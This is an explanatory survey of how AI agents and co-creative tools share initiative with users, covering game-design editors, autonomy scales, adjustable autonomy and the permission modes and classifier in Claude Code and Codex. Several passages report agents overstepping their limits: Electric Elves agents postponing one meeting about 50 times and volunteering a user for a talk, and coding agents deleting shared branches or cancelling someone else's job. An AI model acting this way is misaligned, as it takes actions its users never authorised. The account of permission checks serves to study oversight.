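Asking first is best here. But if she wanted only a single sales figure and could correct a wrong one in three minutes, guessing would waste 0.6 minutes of her time on average, while asking would still take two. With these odds, asking is worthwhile only when a wrong guess would waste more than ten minutes.

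The agent may also be able to look the answer up. If last quarter's report has the answer three times out of four, the agent can read it first and ask only when the answer is missing, which reduces her expected loss to half a minute. The objection is strongest against questions that the agent could have answered with its own tools.

Gulati and colleagues measured how quickly an answer becomes less useful as an agent works. They gave agents incomplete requests and supplied the missing information at fixed points in the task. On the tool-use tasks, agents that never learned the goal succeeded at least once in three tries in 40 per cent of cases. This rose to 78 per cent if they learned the goal after a tenth of the expected actions, but only to 50 per cent after three tenths, and by seven tenths the information no longer helped. Information about which data to use lost its value more gradually.

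The paper's results do not generally support the claim in its abstract that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none. On code repair, agents that learned the goal nine tenths of the way through succeeded 71 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those that never learned it. On the office tasks, agents succeeded so rarely that it made no clear difference when they learned a missing goal.

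When agents could choose when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked its first question after 43 per cent of its actions on average, and Sonnet after 50 per cent. In the example above, the table is finished at roughly that point. By then the user may also have left her desk, and a question she could have answered in two minutes at the start can hold up the report until she returns.

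## Co-creative systems in design, games and writing

The agent in the last example only had to find out which kind of quarter the user meant. Someone designing a game level or writing a story often doesn't know in advance what she wants and works it out by trying things. Horvitz's calculation is hard to apply here because it weighs the probability that the user already has a particular goal. A system can instead show her a possibility she had not considered, and it may help most when it changes her mind.

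### What counts as co-creation

Yannakakis, Liapis and Alexopoulos (2014), in *Mixed-Initiative Co-Creativity*, explain this effect in terms of lateral thinking, which means approaching a problem indirectly. People divide up the possibilities by habit, and an unexpected element can break the habit and make them see the task differently. For example, designers of strategy-game maps tend to make them symmetrical because symmetry is fair to both players. Seeing an asymmetrical map that is still fair shows them that symmetry is only one way to make a map fair.

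"Mixed-Initiative Co-Creativity" defines mixed-initiative co-creation as a person and a computer making something through interaction, with both contributing proactively, though not necessarily to the same degree. "Co-creativity" is the stronger claim that this process fosters the creativity of both, but the paper's study tests only whether it fosters the person's.

The definition excludes spell-checkers and image editors, as well as ordinary level editors, which handle chores such as rendering while the designer supplies all the ideas. At the other extreme, it excludes programs such as SpeedTree, which generates trees by itself. The user sets the parameters beforehand and edits the result afterwards, but takes no part in generating the trees. A chatbot that writes a poem on request and then waits is closer to SpeedTree than to a co-creator.

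Researchers have built many of their co-creative tools for games, where players' rising expectations keep increasing the work of producing unique content (*Boosting Mixed-Initiative Co-Creativity in Game Design*, 2024). The textbook chapter *Mixed-initiative content creation*, by Liapis, Smith and Shaker, who have built such tools, uses Novick and Sutton's division of initiative into choosing the topic, choosing who speaks when, and choosing how to solve the problem. In most of the tools, the designer and the computer share only the second kind. The designer decides what to make and has the final say over it, while the computer can contribute without being asked.

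### Tanagra: pinning some parts and generating the rest

Tanagra is an editor for two-dimensional platform games such as Super Mario World, in which the player jumps between platforms. In her doctoral dissertation, *Expressive Design Tools*, Smith (2012) describes the problem it addresses. Moving one important platform can force the designer to change much of the rest of the level and then replay it to check that it still works.

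Tanagra divides a level into beats. Each beat lasts a set time and contains one player action, such as jumping over a gap or waiting for a hazard to pass. The designer draws platforms on a grid. She can also lengthen, split or delete beats on a timeline below the grid, which changes the level's pace without her editing any platforms.

Suppose she draws one platform in the middle of an empty level, pins it in place and presses the button to generate the rest. A planning program first chooses a pattern for the beats that are still empty. Four patterns fill a single beat: a gap, an enemy, a spring, and a "stomper" that the player must wait for. Four more cover two or three beats, such as a staircase of three gaps. A second program, a constraint solver, then looks for positions that satisfy every condition at once. For a gap between platforms A and B, one condition is

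end of A + width of the gap = start of B

If A ends at column 12 and the gap is three tiles wide, B has to start at column 15. No gap can be wider than the player can jump, crossing the pieces in a beat must take exactly as long as the beat lasts, and the last platform of one beat must be level with the first platform of the next. In the staircase, all three gaps must also have the same width and height. A complete level has thousands of these conditions, and the solver typically found an answer within 5 milliseconds on a computer of the time.

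If no positions work, the planner tries other patterns. For example, a designer might have pinned platforms that leave a gap of two tiles followed by one of four. A staircase cannot fit there, but two separate gaps might. Tanagra never moves anything the designer has pinned, and if it runs out of patterns, it reports the failure to her.

Tanagra also acts without a request. If the designer drags a platform too high to reach, Tanagra rearranges the rest of the level around it, changing as little as possible. If she adds a beat to a finished level, Tanagra fills it. Tanagra makes these changes without her approval, so it has considerable autonomy. She can limit this by pinning things or by pressing a button that pauses its reactions. A later version let her mark which patterns she preferred or disliked for each beat.

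The main limitation is that Tanagra checks only whether a player can finish the level. Smith leaves judging its quality to the designer, who can play the level inside the editor at any time. The solver also stops working on an arrangement after 50 milliseconds, so it can reject one that would have worked, although Smith thought this unlikely.

Contradictory pins are harder to handle because the tool can't tell from the level which one the designer would rather give up. Liapis, Smith and Shaker suggest that a tool could report an error, choose one pin at random, or produce several solutions and ask her to pick. With the last option, the tool responds to the conflict with a clarifying question instead of a failure.

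### Sentient Sketchbook: alternatives while the designer draws

Tanagra completes the designer's level, whereas Sentient Sketchbook proposes different ones. Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius (2013), in *Sentient Sketchbook*, describe how it helps someone sketch a map for a strategy game, in which players gather resources and attack each other's bases:

1. The designer paints a small grid, from 8 by 8 to 16 by 16 tiles, with open ground, obstacles, bases and resources.
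2. After every change, the program checks that each base and resource can be reached from all the others. It scores the map on six measures, such as how many resources lie close to only one base and how evenly the players share these safe resources.
3. Meanwhile, seven genetic algorithms, which are searches modelled on natural selection, start from altered copies of her map. Each works with ten maps for ten generations, combining and altering the more successful ones.
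4. Six of the searches each try to raise one of the six scores. The seventh, called novelty search, looks only for playable maps that differ from one another.
5. The program displays up to twelve of the results as thumbnails at the edge of the window. Selecting one shows how the scores would change, and she can replace her own map with it or carry on drawing.

Novelty search gives each map *i* a score equal to its average distance from the *k* most similar maps:

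ρ(*i*) = (1/*k*) · Σ dist(*i*, μ*ⱼ*)

Here μ*ⱼ* is the *j*-th most similar map, and the distance is the number of tiles on which the two maps differ. If *k* is 3, a map that differs from its three nearest neighbours by 10, 14 and 18 tiles scores 14. The formula doesn't measure quality, so these suggestions only have to be playable. The program never displays unplayable maps, but it keeps them in a separate group because their descendants may be playable and unusual.

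The program starts the search by itself and keeps updating the thumbnails, but nothing enters the map until the designer selects it. Inline completion works similarly, but here the suggestions appear beside the work, where she can easily ignore them. She influences the suggestions only by drawing. One participant in the trial asked for a way to lock some features, as Tanagra's pins do.

In the trial, five people from the games industry, all acquaintances of the researchers, used the program in their own time and completed 24 maps. They adopted 22 suggestions, but none in 9 of the 24 sessions. Some had planned the map before they started, including one who wanted to recreate a map from an old game. Others disliked suggestions that changed the number of bases, which would have meant rethinking the whole design. One complained that for very symmetrical maps, the program produced "a more messy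 version of the same map". Another found the suggestions interesting but could not see how they related to the work in progress.

Sixteen of the adopted suggestions came from the searches that raised a score and six from novelty search, although each approach supplied half of the thumbnails. Designers chose the novel suggestions mainly at the start, when a map was still dull, and the score-based ones near the end, to adjust a nearly finished map. This timing makes sense because a radically different map is of little use to a designer who has already decided on a design.

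In *Designer Modeling for Sentient Sketchbook*, Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius later tried to fit the suggestions to each designer's style, current focus and aims. That would address several of the complaints, but a program that learns that a designer likes symmetry may show her more symmetrical maps and fewer of the lopsided ones that could have changed her mind.

### Did the suggestions change the designers' direction?

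Yannakakis and colleagues used the same trial to test whether suggestions altered the course of the work. They took the seven sessions that produced small maps, laid out all 134 steps, and asked the participants to mark the turning points in one another's sessions. Of the 6 steps in which a designer had adopted a suggestion, 4 were marked by at least two people, compared with 24 of the other 128, or about 19 per cent.

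That large difference rests on very few cases. Four of the six suggestions came from a single session, where one designer drew a symmetrical map and then tried several alternatives in a row. Adopting a suggestion also tends to change many tiles at once, while most other steps change one. The researchers acknowledge that suggestions were easy to recognise. In another session, the suggestion broke the map's symmetry without improving it, and the designer did not continue.

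Yannakakis and colleagues also answer the objection that a user who picks from a row of thumbnails only chooses and creates nothing. They reply that choosing between alternatives is a large part of any creative work, and that the designer shapes the alternatives because each search starts from her latest map. They add a philosophical argument that a tool someone relies on consistently becomes part of her thinking. The designer's influence on the alternatives is enough to answer the objection, and it explains why thumbnails unrelated to her drawing would be a weaker case of co-creation.

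One participant's comment is the best evidence that the program changed what someone wanted. The participant first complained that the suggestions lacked structure, but later started from loose ideas, such as a scattered map or one that pits three players against one. At that point, the participant wrote, "the tool starts pushing you to places you didn't really consider".

### Turn-taking, timing and contribution

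Tanagra and Sentient Sketchbook differ in ways that the word "co-creative" does not capture. *Designing Creative AI Partners with COFI* (Rezwana and Maher, 2022) offers a vocabulary for such differences, the Co-Creative Framework for Interaction design (COFI), and uses it to classify 92 systems from 1996 to 2021 for music, stories, games, drawing, dance and other arts. The table gives COFI's main components.

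| Component | Possibilities | Most common in the 92 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Taking turns, or both at once | Taking turns, 89.1% |
| Timing of initiative | Planned by a fixed rule, or spontaneous | Planned, 86.8% |
| Contribution type | Create something new, extend, transform or refine | Create only, 59.8% |
| Similarity to the partner's work | High or low | High, 69.6% |
| The program's role | Generate, evaluate, or define the concept | Generate only, 79.3% |
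| Channel from program to user | Text, speech, images or movement | None, 82.6% |

In a shared drawing, adding a tree creates something new, adding a branch extends the tree, giving the branch more detail refines it, and turning the branch into a flower transforms it. In these terms, Tanagra mostly extends the designer's level, while Sentient Sketchbook works alongside the designer and offers to transform or refine the map.

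Rezwana and Maher took 73 of the systems from an archive called the Library of Mixed-Initiative Creative Interfaces, but a stricter definition would exclude many of them. Novick and Sutton require a move out of turn to be unanticipated, which rules out a program that always responds when the user has finished. In one example, the user selects an emotion and the program plays music to match, but the user cannot comment on it.

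Grouping similar systems produced three clusters. In the largest, 67 systems take turns with the user and produce something close to what she has just done. Sixteen systems act as advisers that also evaluate her work, and nine improvise with her in real time. Rezwana and Maher call a partner that follows the user "pleasing" and one that offers something different "provoking". Provoking partners are rare, and some designers have avoided them on principle. Tanagra's creators, for example, wanted to ensure that it "does not push its own agenda on the designer". Smith later acknowledged, in a chapter with Liapis and Shaker, that every tool pushes an agenda to some extent, because the choices built into its generator affect what people can make with it. Tanagra's contributions, for instance, all come from its eight patterns.

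People do not always want a system to take more initiative. Rezwana and Maher cite a test of LuminAI, a virtual dance partner, in which people had a worse experience when it took turns with them, because they disliked it taking the lead. Communication from the system may help. Shimon, a robot that plays the marimba, uses gestures to signal its musical intentions, and a study found that these cues helped it and a human musician stay in time.

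The percentages have some limitations. Rezwana and Maher relied on published descriptions, and after two people had agreed on how to classify a quarter of the systems, one of them classified the rest. The survey also ends before chat assistants became common. Chat assistants can communicate with the user, which most of the older systems could not, but in ordinary use they still take turns and contribute when the user has finished.

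### Help with a sentence or a paragraph

CoAuthor, a dataset that Mina Lee, Percy Liang and Qian Yang published in 2022, records 1,445 sessions in which 63 people wrote stories and essays with four differently configured versions of GPT-3. Writers could press a key to see several possible continuations, then accept, edit or ignore them. The dataset includes every keystroke, so researchers can replay a session and see which words came from the writer and which from the model.

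GPT-3 contributed only when the writer asked, so Yannakakis and colleagues would probably not call this mixed-initiative co-creation. The dataset is still useful for studying the quality of GPT-3's language, the new ideas it brought and how well it worked with the writer. Lee and colleagues examined all three and argued that GPT-3's value as a collaborator depends on how one defines good collaboration.

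In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues varied how much help AI gave 131 people writing short argumentative texts. Each person wrote without AI, with suggestions for the next sentence, and with suggestions for the next paragraph. The order varied, and the researchers could compare each person's results across the three conditions.

Sentence suggestions did not significantly improve writing quality or the number of words people wrote in a given time. Paragraph suggestions improved both, and they helped most those who did not write regularly or were less comfortable with technology. Neither kind made the task significantly more taxing, but people felt somewhat less satisfied and had a somewhat weaker sense that the text was their own.

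One possible reason for the weak result with sentences is that a writer has to stop and judge each suggestion, as programmers do with inline completion, but gets only a sentence in return. A paragraph better justifies the interruption, but it also sets more of the argument before the writer has thought it through. Both studies used models now several generations old, and better suggestions might change the quality gains more than the feeling of ownership.

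The experimenters, not the writers, chose the size of the suggestions. Dhillon and colleagues concluded that tools should adapt the amount of help to the person, and one way to do this is to let the writer set it. Such a setting could work as it does in the game editor Tanagra, where a designer pins the parts of a level she cares about and lets the program fill in the rest. A writer could similarly keep the opening and the argument for herself and ask for whole paragraphs of background. A single choice between "sentence" and "paragraph" would not let her do that, nor would it determine when the tool should offer help.

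### Quality, range and control

A company judging only the finished texts from Dhillon and colleagues' experiment would choose paragraph suggestions, but a novelist who cares about having written the book herself might reasonably choose no suggestions. A more accurate measure of quality would not reconcile their preferences.

Researchers also disagree about whether to judge the finished work at all. Yannakakis and colleagues argue that the process matters more, and that an outside rating of the final map would miss how the designer arrived at it. They tested their program without a comparison group, arguing that a control experiment would not necessarily show whether it fostered creativity, whereas designers who were free to ignore its suggestions could show that the suggestions were useful by using them. This defence is only partly convincing, because the designers' choices show that they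 found some suggestions attractive, but not what they would have thought of without them. A better test of whether the program fostered creativity would have given the same people the editor with the thumbnails hidden, and had others judge both the steps and the finished maps.

Like the acceptance rate for code, the number of adopted suggestions can misrepresent how much the suggestions influenced the work. One Sentient Sketchbook user drew an elaborate map, then adopted four suggestions in a row and saved each as a separate map. This counts as heavy use, although the designer was quickly producing variations on a finished idea. A designer who adopts no suggestions but abandons symmetry after seeing the thumbnails is counted as not using them.

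The range of ideas is difficult to measure for a similar reason. Smith analysed the variety of levels that Tanagra can generate, which is a sensible test of a generator but does not show how much of that variety any designer looks at. A designer who accepts the first playable level has explored very little, even if the program could generate thousands.

Control is the most awkward of the three because a co-creative program is supposed to influence what the user wants. *Searching for Sentient Design Tools for Game Development*, a thesis on Sentient Sketchbook, argues that tools can accommodate a designer's intentions or "even subvert them". Subversion seemed much less desirable in the experiment with the opinionated writing assistant, although users of both tools could reject every suggestion.

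Part of the difference is the direction of the influence. Novelty search starts from the designer's own map and searches in many directions, so two designers are likely to end up with different maps. The opinionated assistant pushed all its users the same way, and it didn't show them a row of alternatives where they could have noticed this.

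## Scales of autonomy and what one setting leaves out

Tanagra's pins let the amount of automation vary within a piece of work. Most scales of autonomy instead rate a whole system with one number. The best-known scale comes from research on underwater vehicles.

### Ten levels for one decision

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of vehicles that search the seabed and recover objects. Nobody could yet build a machine to do this work alone, so they considered how an operator and a computer might divide it. They described ten levels of automation in a three-page table, which later authors usually shorten to a list. The short list below applies the levels to an agent that handles a user's email when a client has asked to meet next week.

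| Level | What the computer does | The email agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | She reads the message, checks her calendar and replies |
| 2 | Offers every option | Lists all her free times that week |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Shows two suitable times |
| 4 | Suggests one | Recommends Thursday at two |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Accepts Thursday once she agrees |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Accepts in ten minutes unless she stops it |
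| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Accepts and tells her |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Accepts and tells her if she asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Accepts and tells her if it thinks she should know |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Accepts, and she has no say |

The steps on this scale change different things. From level 2 to level 4, she sees fewer options. Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when she doesn't respond. If she is at lunch, an agent at level 5 sends nothing, while an agent at level 6 accepts the meeting. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what she learns afterwards.

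Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, doubt that the levels are ordered from less autonomy to more. They ask who holds the power when a computer filters the options and the person cannot see the rest. An agent at level 3 that hides Wednesday from a user with no other view of her calendar may influence the result more than an agent at level 5 that makes one proposal she can check.

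They also point out that the scale was originally narrow. Sheridan and Verplank's title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", such as accepting one meeting. Other researchers then applied it to whole jobs, and Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than he and Verplank expected. An agent at level 7 for accepting meetings may be unable to manage the client relationship at all. Johnson and colleagues observe that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if one defines its task narrowly enough.

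### A level for each stage

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) assigns a separate level of automation to each of four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. The next table compares the email agent, set to ask before it sends anything, with an ordinary out-of-office reply.

| Stage | Email agent | Out-of-office reply |
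|---|---|---|
| Gathering | High: opens every message and the calendar | Low: registers that a message has arrived |
| Analysing | High: works out what each sender wants | None |
| Deciding | Middle: recommends a reply | None: the user wrote the reply in advance |
| Acting | Middle: sends the reply once she approves | High: sends it without asking |

The out-of-office reply would rank above the agent on the ten-level list because it sends messages without approval. But many people would worry more about the agent reading all her mail. The four-stage model shows this difference.

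Which stage is automated also affects how well people work. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment on a simulated control task in which people gained most when the computer carried out actions. But when the automation failed, they recovered less well if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. A designer cannot predict either effect from knowing only that a system is "at level 5".

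The stages are less separate than they look in the table. If the agent misreads the client's message, the user bases her reply on that mistake, even though she makes the decision. Johnson and colleagues argue that automating one part of a job changes the parts left to people. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human factors in complex systems, accept that models of this kind may fail to describe how operators behave in those systems.

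The main gap concerning stakes is that one level covers a whole stage. Parasuraman and colleagues told designers to consider the consequences of wrong decisions and actions when they choose a level, but the level chosen for "acting" then applies to both archiving a newsletter and paying an invoice.

### When the person does not answer

Both schemes describe a fixed division of work. In research on adjustable autonomy, agents change that division while they work, partly because people are often away when an agent needs them.

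Around 2000, researchers at the University of Southern California ran into this problem with Electric Elves, a group of office agents that they used themselves. Each person's agent tracked its user's location, moved meetings when the user was late, ordered lunch and helped find speakers for talks. An early version learned from users' past choices when to ask and when to act. One agent postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because the rule it had learned did not account for the nuisance to everyone else. Another agent got no answer from its user and volunteered him for a talk he did not want to give.

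In 2002, Paul Scerri, David Pynadath and Milind Tambe proposed transfer-of-control strategies as an alternative to a single choice between asking and acting. Such a strategy is a plan for who will decide, how long they have, and who takes over if they do not decide in time. It can also include steps that allow more time for the decision, such as postponing a meeting.

Suppose a user is late for a meeting and her agent must decide whether the others should start without her. Her decision is worth 10 points and the agent's 6, because she knows more about the meeting. Each minute the others wait loses half a point. Half the time she is at her desk and answers in two minutes, and otherwise she takes 30 minutes. Postponing the meeting by half an hour loses one point but frees the others to do something else. These figures are invented.

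| Strategy | She answers in 2 minutes | She answers in 30 minutes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent decides at once | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| The agent asks and waits as long as it takes | 9 | −5 | 2 |
| The agent asks, then decides after 4 minutes | 9 | 4 | 6.5 |
| The agent asks, then postpones the meeting after 4 minutes | 9 | 7 | 8 |

Asking without a deadline is the worst plan here, although it gives the decision to the person who would make it best. For the strategy of asking and then deciding at time *T*, the general formula is

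EU(*T*) = ∫₀ᵀ *P*(*t*) · [*Q*ᵤ − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + [1 − ∫₀ᵀ *P*(*t*) d*t*] · [*Q*ₐ − *W*(*T*)]

Here *P*(*t*) is the probability density of an answer at time *t*, *Q*ᵤ and *Q*ₐ are the values of the user's and the agent's decisions, and *W*(*t*) is the loss from waiting until *t*. The first part covers cases where she answers in time, and the second covers the rest. The agent can compare deadlines and choose the one with the highest value.

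The plan depends on the agent's estimates of how quickly the user will reply and how good its own decision would be. Because those estimates change, the agent may wait for her on Monday and go ahead without her on Tuesday, with no setting that accounts for the difference.

### Calling a play

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman, who wrote about delegation to automation in the same decade, gave the user more of the planning. They compared the automation to a sports team that knows a set of named plays. When the captain calls one, the players know roughly what to do and work out the details themselves. The user of an automated system would likewise call a play and could add a goal, required steps, forbidden methods, or limits on time and resources.

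For the email agent, a play might be "settle a date with this client". The user could tell the agent to offer only afternoons, leave the board meeting where it is, and report back by Thursday if the client has not agreed. Within those limits, the agent could write as many messages as it needed. Kasbah's sellers had set similar limits for their programs.

Electric Elves agents were adaptive because they decided for themselves when to transfer control. Delegation is adaptable because the user decides how much to hand over each time. She can better predict what will happen, but she has to spend time giving instructions, and a play covers only what she or its designer foresaw. If the client replies that he is leaving the company, for example, the agent needs a new instruction. The two methods can work together, since a play could include a transfer-of-control plan for when the user does not answer.

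### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, return to a single scale but define each of its five levels by what the user does. They apply all five levels to one agent, keeping its model and tools the same and asking it each time to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

As an *operator*, the user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when she clicks a button, and completes her code. As a *collaborator*, she edits a plan the agent drafted and splits the work with it, perhaps giving it the reading and keeping the data analysis. She can change its work directly or take over a task at any time.

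As a *consultant*, she comments on the agent's plan and findings while the agent leads. She can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over. As an *approver*, she hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs her approval for something important. She can specify in advance which actions need approval, such as any that involve a login screen. As an *observer*, she can read a log of what the agent does and switch it off in an emergency, but she cannot change its course.

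Feng and colleagues use this example to argue that designers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weaker one can safely have more autonomy on a simple, well-defined task. They also distinguish autonomy from *agency*, which depends on what the agent can do with its tools. A program that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy.

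By contrast, *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) defines autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. By that definition, adding an approval button does not make an agent less autonomous, because the agent could still do the work alone. Feng and colleagues' definition suits a discussion of settings better, because a setting can change how much an agent does alone without changing what it is able to do.

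The proposed test of autonomy, however, does not separate an agent's capability from its designer's choices about when it consults the user. The evaluator first runs the agent without help and adds more user involvement only if the agent fails to reach a target score. An agent that reaches the target alone counts as level 5. A better model could therefore raise an agent's level even if the designer had not changed when the agent consults the user.

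Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, accept the distinction between autonomy and agency but argue that designers should not set them independently. An agent that works unsupervised has nobody to correct its mistakes, so its designer should limit what it can affect. Safin and Balta would let an agent scan new laws and post summaries to an internal dashboard with little supervision, because it cannot change any official record. They see far more obstacles to an agent that files contracts by itself. They sketch this relationship without measuring it, but the reasoning is sound. It is also compatible with Feng and colleagues' claim, since a designer can choose an unwise combination.

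### One dial or several

Suppose a user can set only one level of autonomy for everything the email agent does. In one morning the agent opens 150 messages, archives 30 newsletters, drafts 15 replies, sends four and pays one invoice. At level 5, she has to approve all 200 actions. At level 7, she approves none and learns about the payment after the money has gone. If she could tell the agent to ask only before it sends or pays, she would have to approve five.

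A single autonomy setting is inadequate because it applies the same threshold to opening a file and making a payment. Horvitz's threshold rises with the harm a wrong action would do. Safin and Balta distinguish actions on a scale of agency that runs from working on supplied text, through safe local tools and read-only access, to changes that are easy to undo, and finally to payments and official submissions. They treat reversibility as a property of the action, whoever authorises it. A user's approval does not make a payment easier to undo, but a designer could have the agent prepare it as a pending payment that the user can cancel.

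A single level also settles matters that the user might want to decide separately. One is which resources the agent may use, since attaching a brochure to an email is very different from attaching the payroll. Another is how long a permission lasts, perhaps only for the afternoon while she is travelling. A third is who reviews the agent's work, since she might want a colleague to check its messages to clients in her absence. On the ten-level list, the reviewer is always the operator, and time appears only as the veto period at level 6. Feng and colleagues' roles also combine choices. A user who wants the agent to lead the planning, as it does when she is a consultant, might still want to edit its work directly, as a collaborator can.

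A single dial could still take stakes into account. Lumière had one slider, but the program made a separate estimate for each moment. An email agent could likewise weigh the harm of each action and use the dial only to set its overall level of caution. But the user would then not know whether a given setting let the agent make a £50 payment without asking. The agent would also have to recognise which actions are serious, which Feng and colleagues list as an open problem.

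The best argument for a single dial is that people can understand it and remember where they set it. A user can check it before handing over a task and turn it down when something looks wrong. Separate controls that allow, question or forbid each of six kinds of action have 729 possible combinations. She is unlikely to remember which one she chose last month, and a forgotten setting may do more harm than a crude one she knows about.

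Separate rules can also give false reassurance, because a permitted action can lead to a forbidden one. An agent that may email colleagues but may not pay invoices can ask the accounts department to pay one. A user who has forbidden payments may think she has prevented this. If the whole agent were set to ask first, she would see the email before it was sent.

A single level is also easier to communicate. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would apply only to a particular set of tools in a particular environment, and the developer would have to renew it if either changed. The level is therefore informative only alongside a description of the agent's tools and environment.

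The case for setting autonomy levels by kind of action is stronger when one agent can both read files and spend money, because the difference in harm between those actions is much larger than any a user is likely to express by moving a dial one step. The user does not need a rule for every action, though. A dial could govern the many actions that are easy to undo, with a few fixed rules for payments, messages to outsiders and permanent deletion.

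Plays are another way to combine simplicity with detailed control, because the user has to remember only a name, while each play can have different rules for each kind of action. Someone still has to decide what each play permits, and for most people that will be the company that makes the agent.

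## How modes and permission rules work in current agents

Most people who use an agent pick from a short list of modes that its maker has defined. In his June 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Andrej Karpathy called this kind of choice an "autonomy slider". His main example was the code editor Cursor, where pressing Tab completes the code at the cursor, one keyboard shortcut changes a selected passage, another changes the whole file, and a fourth command lets an agent change anything in the project. The search service Perplexity offers a quick search, a longer "research" mode, and a "deep research" run that takes about ten minutes. The user picks a position on the slider for each task, depending on how complex it is.

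Karpathy wanted a slider because people need time to check the work. A model can produce 1,000 lines of code almost instantly, but someone still has to check them for bugs, so he preferred to work in small steps. The slider positions in Cursor mostly set how much the program produces before the user looks at it. Permission modes separately control whether a coding agent may run a command or delete a file along the way.

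Karpathy took another example from his five years working on driver assistance at Tesla. Wang (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, summarises it as a slider from level 1 to level 4. Here the company moved the slider by automating more of the driving over the years. Karpathy urged developers to make their products more autonomous over time in the same way, but warned them to be patient. A self-driving car had taken him around Palo Alto without a mistake in 2013, and twelve years later engineers were still working on the problem.

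### One deletion, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to tidy up a project, and the agent proposes a command that deletes a folder of old reports. As Anthropic documented the program in late November 2026, the proposal goes through these steps:

1. **Standing rules.** If she has a "deny" rule that matches the command, Claude Code blocks it in every mode. An "ask" rule brings up an approval prompt, and an "allow" rule normally lets the command run.
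2. **Critical locations.** If the command would delete her home folder or the entire project folder, an "allow" rule is not enough. In auto mode, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown.
3. **The mode.** If no rule applies, manual mode shows her an approval prompt. The mode that accepts edits normally runs the command, because the folder is inside the project. Auto mode sends it to a second model, the classifier, along with a note on whether the project contains changes she has not yet committed to its version history.
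4. **Execution.** If she uses the sandbox, the operating system limits which files the command can change.
5. **Refusal.** If the classifier blocks the command, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer or ask her.

The countdown in step 2 is a simple transfer-of-control plan. If she does not answer, Claude Code refuses the deletion and the agent carries on with other work. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses such deletions immediately until she sends a new message. At level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the action goes ahead if the person does not respond.

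OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers in Codex, the company's coding agent. A sandbox limits what Codex can do, and an approval policy determines when it has to ask. By default, Codex may write only in the workspace, which is mainly the current project folder. If the old reports are there, Codex deletes them at once unless a rule singles out the deletion command. If they are elsewhere on the computer, Codex has to request approval from the user or an automated reviewer.

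The two programs can therefore treat the same deletion differently. Codex's default depends mainly on where the folder is, while Claude Code's classifier also bases its decision on what would be lost and whether the user asked for the deletion. Codex's sandbox partly compensates by keeping the project's version history read-only, so the programmer can usually recover any report she had committed. OpenAI recommends this default only for folders under version control, where mistakes are easier to undo, and suggests a read-only mode for others.

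### The modes compared

The table combines information from Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* (revised November 2026) and *权限*, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's permissions guide (September 2026).

| Setting | What runs at once | What the user has to approve | Who reviews the other actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: Manual | Reading | Most edits, commands and network use | The user |
| Claude Code: Accept edits | Reading, edits and common file commands in the project | Most other commands | The user |
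| Claude Code: Plan | Reading | The finished plan, before any edits | The classifier reviews exploratory commands, if available |
| Claude Code: Auto | Reading and edits in the project | Actions under an "ask" rule, and further actions after repeated blocks | The classifier |
| Claude Code: Don't ask | Reading and actions approved in advance | Nothing, because it refuses everything else | Nobody |
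| Claude Code: Bypass permissions | Almost everything | A few actions, such as deleting the home folder | Nobody |
| Codex: Ask for approval | Reading, edits and routine commands in the workspace | Internet use and actions outside the workspace | The user |
| Codex: Auto-review | The same as above | A few kinds of request, such as control of a desktop app | A reviewer agent |
| Codex: Full access | Everything, including internet use | Nothing | Nobody |

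Permission modes with similar names can behave very differently. In Claude Code's Manual mode, a programmer has to approve the command that runs her tests unless she has a rule allowing it. Under Codex's "Ask for approval", the tests run without a prompt because the sandbox confines them. She can get a similar result in Claude Code by combining Manual mode with the optional sandbox.

The modes also don't form a single scale from restrictive to permissive. Despite its permissive-sounding name, "Don't ask" refuses anything the user has not already approved, so it suits automated jobs with a fixed list of commands. Anthropic recommends the bypass mode only inside an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, where the agent cannot damage the user's own system.

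OpenAI used to offer a stricter policy that asked before running any command outside a trusted set, even within the sandbox. According to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on an independent blog, OpenAI removed this policy on 20 August 2026. A session that still uses the old setting now stops with an error. This is safer than starting in a looser mode, which the user might not notice.

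An employer can narrow the choice further. OpenAI (2026) describes how it runs Codex for its own staff. Administrators allow only the read-only and workspace sandboxes, which rules out full access, and employees cannot override this. The network policy permits expected sites, blocks a public text-sharing site, and requires approval for unfamiliar sites. Other rules let Codex view proposed code changes without asking. Employees can still choose whether to approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session.

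### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples of overreach that the classifier should catch, where the agent was trying to help but did more than the user had authorised. When one user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", it tried to delete branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. When another said "cancel my job", it picked the running job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else.

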